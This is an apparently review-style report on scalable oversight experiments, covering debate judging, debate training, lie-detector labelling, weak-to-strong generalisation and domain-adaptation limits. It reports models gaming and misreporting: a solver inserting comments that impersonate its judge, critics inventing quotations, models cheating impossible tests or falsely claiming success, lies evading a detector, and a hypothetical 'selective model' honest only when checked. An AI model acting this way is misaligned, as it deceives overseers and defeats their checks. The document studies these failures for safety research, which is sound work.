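*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the benefit depended on hiding the text. It used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less capable. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. But except on questions with a hidden article, judges who answered without help did about as well as after a debate, or only slightly worse. Even on the questions with a hidden article,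 a judge who read the article did better than one who read a debate about it.

When the model chose its own answer, a judge who heard only a consultant was equally convinced by right and wrong answers, so training on these verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. When an opponent argued back, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often but was much better at recognising wrong ones.

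### Newer debate experiments

Two later experiments involved people who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after a consultancy. The drop after consultancy was largest among people who started with mainstream beliefs, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% because half of the time a capable model was arguing them out of a correct view.

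Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The improvement after debate is real, but the final accuracy is low, because guessing between two statements would give 50%. People in the consultancy condition also started ten points higher, so they had fewer false beliefs to correct.

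Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related question that the debate had not covered. The judges' accuracy on it rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after. The researchers describe this increase as transfer across subtopics, but it was not statistically significant (p = 1.0) and may well be due to chance.

Language models did not benefit as reliably as people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall was not quite significant. Larger panels of model judges did not help. When panels of identical models discussed their verdicts, a lone member with the right answer switched more often than a lone member with the wrong answer. These results are a problem for automated training, which would use models as judges because people are too slow.

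One explanation for the mixed results is that debate can only help if the other side knows something the judge does not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and grid puzzles. A model proposed a solution, and a critic of the same strength could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then labelled the solution right or wrong. The oracle was a program test or the hidden answer to the puzzle. The labels were scored with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions. The critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

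In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. With only five pairs, it is hard to tell whether these conditions or general capability explain the difference. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit and that further rounds added nothing measurable.

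The improvement came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions that they rejected hardly changed. Approving a wrong solution is worse for training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model to produce more solutions like it, whereas a mistaken rejection withholds a reward.

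Very weak judges may need a format other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step towards a shared answer. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this procedure than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A shared answer is probably easier to follow than an argument, but if both advisers make the same mistake, nobody will point it out.

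### Whether the judge rewards honesty

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to comparing debate and consultancy by the judge's accuracy. When researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, a win for debate mostly means that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing only the wrong one. If the consultant chooses its own answer instead, accuracy depends on how honest current models are. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would therefore be more than 90% accurate without doing any oversight.

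They propose measuring how much better a model does with the judge by arguing for the truth. Their agent score difference (ASD) is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an agent argues for that one. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1.

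Suppose a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing an agent defend it, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing an agent defend that one. Using natural logarithms, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6 = −0.22 + 0.51 ≈ 0.29. Because the ASD is positive, an agent rewarded for convincing the judge does better by telling the truth. But this judge sides with whatever the agent argues for, so the judge is right only half of the time when researchers assign the answers at random. The judge who believes everything gives each answer a probability of 1 after hearing it defended, so the ASD is zero, even though that judge is more than 90% accurate with an honest model.

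Accuracy is a reasonable measure for a simultaneous debate between two copies of the same model. The judge reads the same transcript whichever copy we call the agent, so p(false) is 1 − p(true). If the judge gives the true answer 0.8, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.2 ≈ 1.39, and it rises as the judge becomes more confident in the truth. In consultancy, the two probabilities can vary independently, so accuracy no longer shows what behaviour the judge rewards.

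In a small experiment with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate had the highest ASD of the methods that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried. Consultancy did worse than a baseline in which the judge ignores the agent and rewards it for agreeing with what the judge already believes. It also did worse than a version in which the judge read one argument and could not ask questions. Talking to the consultant seems to have made this judge easier to manipulate. (They scored the experiment with squared errors, because the logarithm becomes infinite when a probability is zero.)

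The ASD has weaknesses too. The agents lied only because the researchers told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive through training might be much better at it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on current models simulating dishonesty reasonably well. The ASD is also an average, so it can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose it is 0.29 on 90 questions and −0.29 on the other ten. The average is 0.23, but a model that can recognise the ten questions will score highest by telling the truth on the 90 and lying on the ten.

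### Training on the verdicts

Training makes a model produce more of the answers that earn higher rewards, so an inaccurate judge can still train a model well. Suppose a harsh judge approves only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, the judge is right 57.5% of the time, but a right answer is four times as likely to earn a reward. Recchia and colleagues make a related point about debates on difficult questions. Judges may become less accurate because the arguments are harder to follow, which need not reward dishonesty, or because debaters are winning more often with false claims. The second would be much more serious, but we can't tell from the judge's accuracy which is happening.

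Even researchers who train the debaters do not always measure how well the trained model answers questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to win debates about QuALITY stories and scored the judge's verdicts against the answer key. The researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so the debaters had no answers of their own to score.

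Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured all three outcomes in one experiment. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Each round of debate training worked as follows:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. A second copy of the model, acting as the critic, argues that the solution is wrong.
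3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.
5. Training adjusts the model in both roles, while the judge stays the same.

The researchers compared this with training on the judge's votes without a critic and training directly on the answer key. In the first two versions, they used the key only for scoring. The table gives accuracy on problems the model had not trained on. For the trained models, this is the highest accuracy reached at any point in training.

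| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, solving the problems itself | 66.7 |
| Model trained on verdicts without a critic | 72.6 |
| Model trained on verdicts after a debate | 74.7 |
| Model trained on the answer key | 77.3 |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. Their floor is the model trained without a critic, so the figure measures what the critic added. If we instead use the judge's own score as the floor, as in weak-to-strong experiments, training recovers about 76% of the gap with the critic and 56% without it.

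The two-point difference between the peaks understates the benefit of debate, because only someone with an answer key can stop training at the peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts agreed less and less with the answer key. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy held up.

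The critic can learn to fool the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so the researchers limited objections to 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. When they weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and bluffed, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable, and the model then reached almost the same accuracy as with the stronger judge and no reply.

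In another run with the weakened judge, the researchers instructed both players to mislead it. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts were worse, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in the run without those instructions. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar result in a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, where the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections while the solver's accuracy rose. These results make sense if a dishonest critic lowers the reward for right and wrong solutions alike, so that right solutions still get more reward. They would be less reassuring for a developer who also wants to use the critic's objections, since training had taught the critic to make them up.

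Both outcomes were poor in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiments, described at the beginning. The hidden program tests showed that the model's programs hardly improved and that the students became worse at recognising wrong ones. The researchers would have missed the second problem if they had tested the students only on programs from the original model.

### Lie detectors in preference training

Verdicts might be harder to manipulate if they were based on the model's internal activity instead of a judge's opinion. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested such a method at FAR.AI, a research organisation, in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). A simple classifier reads the model's internal activity while the model processes a response, and flags the response if it looks deceptive. Flagged responses go to a trusted but expensive labeller, and the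 rest go to a cheap one that a plausible lie can fool. Ordinary RLHF on the resulting preferences then produces the final model.

The oracle was DolusChat, a dataset that pairs a truthful and a deceptive response to the same request. Its labels were used to train the detector. The main result was how often the trained model gave deceptive responses that the detector missed. With a detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, this rate fell from 34% for a Llama model with one billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Qwen models showed the same trend. Larger models might have done no better, because a more capable model can learn more precisely which lies the cheap labeller accepts.

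Training the model also changed the detector's performance. Undetected lies made up 14% of the largest model's responses. Since lies can't outnumber responses, the detector must have missed at least 14% of that model's lies, compared with 1% of those in the training data. This happened even though the researchers used the detector only for labelling, partly to give the model less opportunity to learn to evade it. The detector's accuracy on the original responses was therefore a poor guide to how many lies it would miss later.

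DolusChat is also an easy test because the lie is always apparent from the rest of the conversation. A monitor that reads the text can spot the lie and would do better than the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues next want to test the method on lies that the text doesn't reveal, where it would be most useful to a developer.

A simpler version of the method penalises flagged responses without using a trusted labeller. It worked almost as well on DolusChat, where the detector rarely flagged honest responses. But for a new task, a developer may have no labelled lies and would have to train the detector on another dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this with two other collections of true and false statements. The detectors kept undetected deception about as low as before but raised many more false alarms. When set to catch 90% of lies, the original detector had flagged 0.3% of honest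 responses from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. The transferred detectors flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. At the higher rates, the trusted labeller would have to review so many honest responses that the method would save little labelling, and the simpler version would penalise the model for those honest responses.

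## The argument from test domains to domains without an oracle

Hollinsworth and colleagues could count the false alarms from their transferred lie detectors because the responses they tested them on came with labels. In a target domain nobody can do this, so a developer has to argue from results obtained elsewhere. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The oracle in the test domain measures what people care about in the target domain.
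2. The supervisor in the experiment makes the same kinds of mistakes as the real supervisor will make.
3. The knowledge that people want from the model is as easy to draw out in the target domain as in the test domain.
4. The model behaves the same way whether or not anybody can check its answers.
5. Therefore the method will recover about the same share of the performance gap in the target domain.

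Burns and colleagues do not claim all of this for their experiments. They say their design removes one of the main disanalogies (differences between the test and the target situation that could change the result) in earlier work, and they name two that remain. But anyone who treats a PGR as evidence about the million-line program relies on something like these five steps.

### What the oracle measures

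Researchers have several kinds of oracle, and their faults are mostly unrelated. Program tests miss bad design, maintainers disagree about taste, and exam keys contain wrong answers. If a method scores well against all of them, it is probably improving something they all measure, most likely correctness. That is a good reason to accept the first premise for target tasks where people want correctness.

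Sometimes no oracle has ever measured what people want to know. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) discuss whether an advanced AI system will take harmful actions after its release. They point out that nobody can safely put such a system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as a model's answers on an honesty test. An oracle can score those answers, but researchers have to judge without one how much the answers reveal about what the system will do after release.

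The preference data of Burns and colleagues raise a different problem. A student that copies its weak supervisor's preferences perfectly gets a PGR of 0, even though copying them would seem to be success if the supervisor stands for humanity. The scoring makes sense only if the supervisor's labels are mistaken attempts to express what people want, as they might be if people had to choose between two chemical plant designs they didn't understand.

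A critic can reply that people in that position would not give labels that are close to guesses. They would instead tell the model that they want a plant that works and hurts nobody, and rely on its ability to follow instructions. This may well be a better plan. But it assumes that a model that learned to follow instructions on tasks people understand will also follow them on tasks people don't understand, so it needs the same kind of argument.

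### Whether the stand-in makes the right mistakes

A small model and a human reviewer both make mistakes because the task is too hard for them, so their errors are concentrated on particular questions. This makes a small model a better stand-in for the reviewer than true labels with random noise added. Researchers can also repeat the experiment with supervisors of many sizes, as Burns and colleagues did.

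However, the supervisors may have been unusually hard for the students to copy. A very capable language model will probably be good at predicting what a person would say about a piece of work, because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing. The students had no such training in predicting small models, and earlier research had found that models struggle to match another model's predictions even when they have the capacity. Burns and colleagues call this disanalogy imitation saliency. If future models can easily copy human judgements, including the mistakes, they may do so instead of reporting what they know, and the PGRs from today's experiments will be too optimistic.

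Burns and colleagues ran three sets of tests on this. The first used a medium-sized model's internal representation of each question in a science dataset, which is a long list of numbers. Each weak supervisor was a simple classifier that used only the first part of the list, and its student was a simple classifier that used all of it. The student could copy the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest of the list. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000. The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors, and agreed with them considerably more often than the supervisors were right.

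The researchers then replaced these labels with true labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match each supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on the flipped labels were much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used the first 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as this supervisor had been without the flips, which means it removed the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones.

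The second set of tests used the full language models. Burns and colleagues again started from true labels and flipped enough of them to match a small model's accuracy, but they chose which labels to flip in several ways:

- at random
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- on the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- on the questions where the strong ceiling model was most confidently right

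PGR varied greatly between these sets of labels, although all were equally accurate. Students trained with random flips often kept improving throughout, while those trained with a real small model's mistakes often improved at first and then began to learn the mistakes. They learned the mistakes much sooner when these were on the longest questions. So even if a developer knows that human reviewers and a small model are both right 70% of the time, the small model's PGR could be a poor guide to the reviewers'.

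In the last test, Burns and colleagues made copying as easy as possible by adding to every question a sentence that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. On average, the students then recovered almost none of the performance gap. PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training. With the confidence loss, which rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks.

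This is an extreme case, because the student only had to read one word in the question. A model that works for people has to infer what they would say, which is harder even if it can predict people well. The result therefore suggests how far PGR could fall, but a real loss is likely to be smaller. It is still worrying because the loss should grow as models become more capable and better at predicting people.

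One way to find out is to use people as the weak supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders supervise the strongest current models and checking whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. Children are a better stand-in than small models in one important respect, because the student was trained on a great deal of text about how people think. But children make familiar mistakes about science, which many books correct, whereas the training text would contain no corrections of an expert's mistakes about a subject that nobody has worked out yet.

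### Knowledge the model never saw anyone express

The third premise rests on the idea behind weak-to-strong training, that a model which can do a task well already represents it and the supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge. The language experiments support this idea, since larger students recovered a larger share of the gap. If the trend continued, knowledge would become easier to elicit as models improved.

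Pretraining leakage, the second disanalogy that Burns and colleagues name, undermines this evidence. The strong models were pretrained on a lot of human writing, which very likely included simple science questions and answers much like those in the test. Even the chess models were pretrained on games by players rated at least 1800, a good club standard, although these games contained the moves people played rather than the best ones. The weak labels may therefore have brought out something that had appeared many times in the pretraining data.

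Superhuman knowledge would not be in the training text, because no human has written it down. A model might learn it by trial and error, or from patterns across millions of documents. The model could then use it without having been trained on any statement of it, which might make the knowledge harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage improves prompting results more than fine-tuning results, because prompting works best when the model already gives the answer a high probability.

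The researchers tested for leakage with the image experiment described earlier, in which two students recovered 58% and 42% of the gap. The supervisor was AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The students came from DINO, a method for training models on images without labels. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of each, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs. So weak labels can draw out knowledge that a model learned without labels or words.

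The image test is encouraging but easy in one respect. Photographs fall fairly naturally into groups by the objects they show, and a model that learns from images alone will probably form many of those groups. Programs with a hidden backdoor may not form a natural group, since they were written to look like other programs. The DINO models also couldn't have predicted human judgements, because they had never seen any. The experiment therefore removes leakage but doesn't address the problem of easy copying.

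### What learning theory can guarantee

Researchers in domain adaptation, an older branch of machine learning, have studied a simpler version of the inference. They ask when a model trained on labelled examples from one domain, the source, will work in another, the target, where labels are few or missing. For example, a spam filter trained on many people's email has to work for a new user, whose email looks different. The source corresponds to the test domain in this report.

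Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly this can go for yes-or-no questions. Apart from a term that shrinks as the samples grow,

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Two models of the type under study may disagree more often in one domain than in the other. Half the divergence is the largest such difference in disagreement rate, over all pairs of these models. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any one model of this type achieves, and that model is called the joint model.

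The proof takes four steps:

1. The student's target error is at most the joint model's target error plus the rate at which the two models disagree in the target.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source plus half the divergence.
3. In the source, the two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as their two source errors added together.
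4. The joint model's two errors add up to λ, which leaves the student's source error and half the divergence.

Suppose a student is wrong on 10% of the test domain, half the divergence is 15 percentage points, and the joint model is wrong on 2% of each domain. Then λ is 4 points and the student's target error is at most 29%. If the joint model is instead wrong on 2% of the test domain and 40% of the target domain, λ is 42 points and the limit rises to 67%, which is worse than guessing.

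A developer can measure the source error with the oracle and estimate the divergence using only unlabelled examples from both domains. Ben-David and colleagues approximated the divergence by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart, which is easier when the divergence is larger. But λ includes the joint model's error in the target domain, and measuring that error requires comparing the model's answers there with true ones. Anyone with enough true answers to do this accurately could train on them directly and would not need the source domain.

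Researchers usually assume that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues did so for reviews of different products on Amazon, since a classifier that looks for positive and negative words should work for both books and kitchenware. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that λ can become substantial when developers process the data to make features carry over better between domains. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that bringing the domains closer may not be enough if no model does well on both.

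For oversight, there seems to be an excellent reason to expect a small λ. A model that always reports the truth makes no errors in either domain, so λ is zero if the type of model under study includes one.

A type of model flexible enough to include the truthful one also includes many others. One of them might agree with the truthful model on every test question but contradict it on 30% of the target questions, which would make half the divergence at least 30 percentage points. If it contradicted the truthful model on every target question, the limit would be at least 100% and guarantee nothing. Large language models are almost certainly this flexible, because they can easily distinguish an exam question from a million-line program. Ben-David and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with much simpler models, since the estimated distance for some pairs of products was already well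 above one half. The formula still shows where an assumption is needed.

A better learning algorithm cannot remove the need for that assumption. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) imagine points along a line. The odd-numbered points belong to the source and are all labelled "no". The even-numbered points belong to the target, and their hidden labels could be all "yes" or all "no". The learner sees the same data either way, so if it does well in one case, it does badly in the other. The paper proves that for every learner there is some labelling of the target on which, with probability at least one half, the learner is wrong at least half of the time.

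In this example no point belongs to both the source and the target, so no point can have different labels in the two. Saying that the truth is the same everywhere therefore does not help much. The same rule about what counts as correct may apply to a short function and a million-line program, but a verdict on one does not logically determine the verdict on the other.

Giving more weight to the test examples that most resemble the target can reduce the target error or increase it, and a learner may be unable to tell which from its data. The same theoretical work describes two situations in which a learner sees exactly the same data. In one, the reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to almost zero, while in the other it raises the error from zero to almost 100%. These are worst cases, and the researchers agree that learning often carries over between domains in practice. It does so because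 real domains are related in ways that the theorems do not assume, and anyone arguing for an oversight method has to identify such a relation.

These theorems don't support a claim about PGR, for two further reasons. First, they cover a model that is trained in one domain and used in another, but a developer using weak-to-strong training might train a new student on the real supervisor's labels in the target domain. Second, they bound an error rate, and PGR can change when the student's error rate does not. Suppose a student is wrong on 20% of questions in both domains. In the test domain, the supervisor is wrong on 40% and the ceiling model on 10%, so PGR is 20/30, or 0.67. In the target domain, the supervisor is wrong on 25% and the ceiling model on 5%, so PGR is 5/20, or 0.25.

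### Three models that an oracle might confuse

Suppose three strong models all compute the right answer to every question but differ in what they output. The truthful model outputs the right answer. The mimic predicts what its supervisor would say and outputs that. The selective model outputs the right answer wherever somebody could check it, and behaves like the mimic everywhere else.

The contrast between the truthful model and the mimic comes from work on a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider central to alignment. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, they imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some sequences of actions tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever has really happened. The model "knows" about the tampering, and the problem is to train it to tell people. Friedl and colleagues (2026) define the problem formally,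 with questions about facts about the world that the person asking cannot observe.

In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a camera shows the same picture of a diamond in two worlds. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera. A model that mimics human answers gives the same answer in both worlds, because a person would see the same picture, while a truthful model gives different answers. If the training examples include only cases where the person's answer is right, the two models give identical answers throughout training, and nobody can tell from those answers which one the training produced.

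An oracle can tell them apart because it gives the right answers to questions the supervisor gets wrong. Suppose each domain has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the supervisor is right on 70 in the test domain and 60 in the target domain. The last column shows scores that nobody can measure.

| | Test domain, right answers | Test domain, agreement with supervisor | Target domain, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
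| Truthful model | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Mimic | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| Selective model | 100 | 70 | 60 |

If the ceiling model also scores 100, the truthful model and the selective model each have a PGR of 1, and the mimic has a PGR of 0. The oracle test therefore separates the mimic from the other two models. It cannot separate the truthful model from the selective model, even with more questions of the same kind, because both give the same answer to every such question.

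All the evidence against the mimic comes from the 30 test questions that the supervisor gets wrong. If the supervisor were right on 98 of the 100, only two questions would distinguish the mimic from the truthful model, so test domains where the supervisor does poorly are more informative. The evidence also weakens if the oracle shares the supervisor's mistakes. If they shared ten mistakes, the truthful model's score would fall to 90 and the mimic's would rise to 80.

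Training can give a model a reason to be selective, provided the model can recognise which questions are checkable. Suppose a developer trains on the oracle's labels for the 100 test questions and, having nothing better, on the supervisor's labels for the 100 target questions. The truthful model matches 160 of the 200 labels, the mimic matches 170 and the selective model matches all 200. A model can therefore become selective without any intent to deceive, by learning to give the answer that the labels reward on each kind of question.

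Training tends to find a model that is easy to reach from where it started, which is not always the one that fits the labels best. "Report what you know" may be easier to learn than the selective model's two rules plus a way of choosing between them. Weak-to-strong training is also less likely to produce the selective model than training on a mixture of labels, because the student learns from weak labels in the test domain as well. These are reasonable grounds for hoping that training won't produce the selective model, but a high PGR does not strengthen them.

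Models can probably recognise checkable questions easily, since a question with four options looks like an exam and a small program that comes with tests looks like a benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues describe how an AI agent that builds a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py" and so accidentally reveal its purpose to the model being tested. They add that models can work out who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognise a test from details that no human reviewer would think to check. It is therefore likely that models can tell many tests from real use, but this does not establish how often they act differently as a result.

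A model's behaviour can also change because the task is harder, whether or not it suspects it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 by default tried to cheat the tests on 45% of these tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts. Researchers noticed because they knew the tasks were impossible. Tasks in the target domain will often be too hard for the model, and nobody will know which ones.

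The best argument that test results at least show what a model can do comes from *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*, where sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one could. The hypothesis is that if a model can do a task and is not wildly superhuman, and people can check whether it has done the task, then existing training techniques can almost always get the model to do it. For example, suppose a blue banana would appear on a computer's screen only if somebody had hacked the computer. People who have no idea how to hack it can still train a model to make the banana appear, and if the model never manages to, it probably can't. The hypothesis is plausible for tasks that people can check in this way. But it implies that the truthful model and the selective model will both behave well in the test domain, and it implies nothing about how either will behave in the target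 domain, which has no oracle.

### Research tasks that nobody can mark

Bowkis and colleagues apply these worries to a plan that several AI developers take seriously, in which AI agents research how to make their successors safe. The agents would gradually take over the work, and people would rely on the resulting evidence to decide whether to release the next model. The researchers think this plan could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if, as they assume for the sake of argument, the agents are not secretly working against anyone.

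They divide research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. A crisp task has a clear standard of success on which experts agree, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no clear standard, but some are still easy to judge. Almost anybody can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define "bus". The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one.

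Developers can train agents on crisp tasks, which are easy to score, and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that are not. Suppose the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A developer might instead train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks look similar, and learning to predict the results may teach the agent a lot about what makes models lie. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict the results of flawed tests. The developer chose the substitute task because they had no way to score the true one, so they can't detect this problem by scoring the agent on the true task.

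Models already do well on fuzzy tasks such as writing, after training that relies heavily on tasks with clear answers, and this might be evidence that skill transfers from one to the other. Bowkis and colleagues reply that direct training on human judgements better explains this success, since readers can give useful feedback on writing. If they are right, progress in writing is weak evidence about tasks where human judgements are wrong. The disagreement depends on whether good research judgement is a single skill used in both crisp and fuzzy work. If it is, training on enough crisp tasks should improve both. The history of science gives some reason to doubt that it is, since nineteenth-century physicists were extremely good at calculation and experiment but widely accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

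A developer might hope to use an oversight method and fix it when it goes wrong, which is how most sciences correct their mistakes. Physicists, for example, abandoned the aether only after Michelson and Morley's measurements of 1887 had counted against it and Einstein had published special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues object that the first clear sign of a mistake in oversight could be the release of a dangerous model. The objection is strongest for decisions that people cannot reverse. In everyday work, such as reviewing code that can be rolled back, developers can learn from many of their failures, although they will never discover some of them.

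Bowkis and colleagues also warn against adding up evidence as if each piece were independent. Suppose an oversight method that would fail in the target domain has an even chance of passing any one test. If ten tests are independent, it will pass all of them about once in a thousand times. But if there is a 10% chance that the tests share a feature that lets the method pass every time, it will pass all ten at least 10% of the time. Test domains always share one such feature, since each has an oracle. Success in ten of them is therefore much weaker evidence about the target domain than ten independent successes would be.

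Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about the drift between training and later use, because developers can continue to train a model on the new data it encounters. This helps only if somebody can label the new data correctly. In a domain without an oracle, the new labels would come from the same fallible supervisor, and further training could make a mimic imitate that supervisor more accurately.

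### Building closer analogies

Burns and colleagues recommend better experiments to address these problems. They call a set-up analogous if its results do not depend on assumptions that will stop being true for future models. They advise researchers to list every assumption they can think of, then vary the set-up to see whether the result holds. The tests with artificial labels did this for the assumption about the supervisor's mistakes, and the result did not hold up well.

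Some of the advice concerns which methods to study. Burns and colleagues prefer fine-tuning to prompting, since a prompt encourages a model to continue with plausible human text, which will not contain superhuman answers. They also want researchers to move beyond yes-or-no questions to tasks with complicated outputs. And they think a method should be of some use now. For example, training GPT-4 to follow instructions with only GPT-3-level supervision would save work and give some sign that the research is on the right track. But they caution that usefulness today is far from enough, and that researchers often pursue it at the expense of a realistic set-up.

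An experiment can remove one disanalogy and still have another. The image experiment removed leakage, but its students could not imitate people. The experiment that put the verdict in the question made imitation easy, but it used language tasks that the models had probably seen before. A closer test would use a student that has never seen the answers expressed and can predict its supervisor very well.

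The size of the gap between supervisor and student also matters. Burns and colleagues assume that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman, so weak-to-strong training might have to bridge a gap of at most about four orders of magnitude in effective computation. Their experiments covered gaps of up to seven orders of magnitude, which is a wide enough range if that assumption holds. But PGR fell as the gap widened in the chess experiments, so researchers need to measure the effect of the gap separately for each kind of task.

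For fuzzy research tasks, Bowkis and colleagues propose two stand-ins with known answers. One is a task that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, as in sandwiching. The other is a research question that scientists settled after the model's training data ends. An agent judges what the notes and data from the middle of the project imply, and researchers compare its judgement with what turned out to be true. This resembles the target domain more closely than an exam does, because even the experts did not know the answer at the time. But it still favours questions that somebody managed to settle, and human judgement may be least reliable on questions that remain open after decades.

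However closely a test domain resembles the target domain, it must have an oracle, or researchers cannot score the oversight method there. They can still treat one test domain as the target, keep its answers hidden until the method is finished, and measure how much the method's score drops when it moves there from another domain.

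## Experiments that change the domain between training and testing

An experiment in which one test domain stands in for the target works as follows:

1. Researchers choose two domains with oracles, a source domain and a held-out domain.
2. In the source domain, they train a supervisor, a student and a ceiling model, and calculate PGR.
3. They make every remaining choice, such as how long to train, using source labels only.
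4. They run the finished student on the held-out domain.
5. They uncover the held-out labels, score the student, and check whether the source results predicted that score.

Step three is the easiest to get wrong. If researchers adjust the training and retest after the student does badly, they are using the held-out labels to guide the method, which they could not do in a real target domain. They also need many pairs of domains, because each pair provides only one prediction to check.

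A developer might use a source score to estimate how accurate the student will be in a new domain, or only to choose between methods. If every method loses ten points in the new domain, the estimates will be ten points too high, but the developer will still choose the best method.

### Reward models trained on one set of preferences

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, ran this experiment with reward models. They used six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, that record which of two answers is better. In each dataset, a small model supervised an eight-billion-parameter student, as in other weak-to-strong experiments. They tested each student on its own dataset and on the other two datasets in its category. With two model families, Llama and Qwen, this gave 24 pairs of source and held-out datasets.

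They compared each student with two other copies of the strong model, all tested on the held-out dataset. Let A be the accuracy of the copy trained on the held-out dataset's own true labels, B the accuracy of the copy trained on the source's true labels, and C the accuracy of the student, which learned from weak labels in the source. Then

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

The left side is the student's total gap. A − B is the transfer loss, which remains even when the source labels are correct. B − C is the extra loss from using weak labels instead of true ones. The table gives averages in percentage points. The second column gives the gap to the ceiling model on the source dataset.

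| Method | Gap in source | Gap in held-out dataset | Transfer loss | Loss from weak labels |
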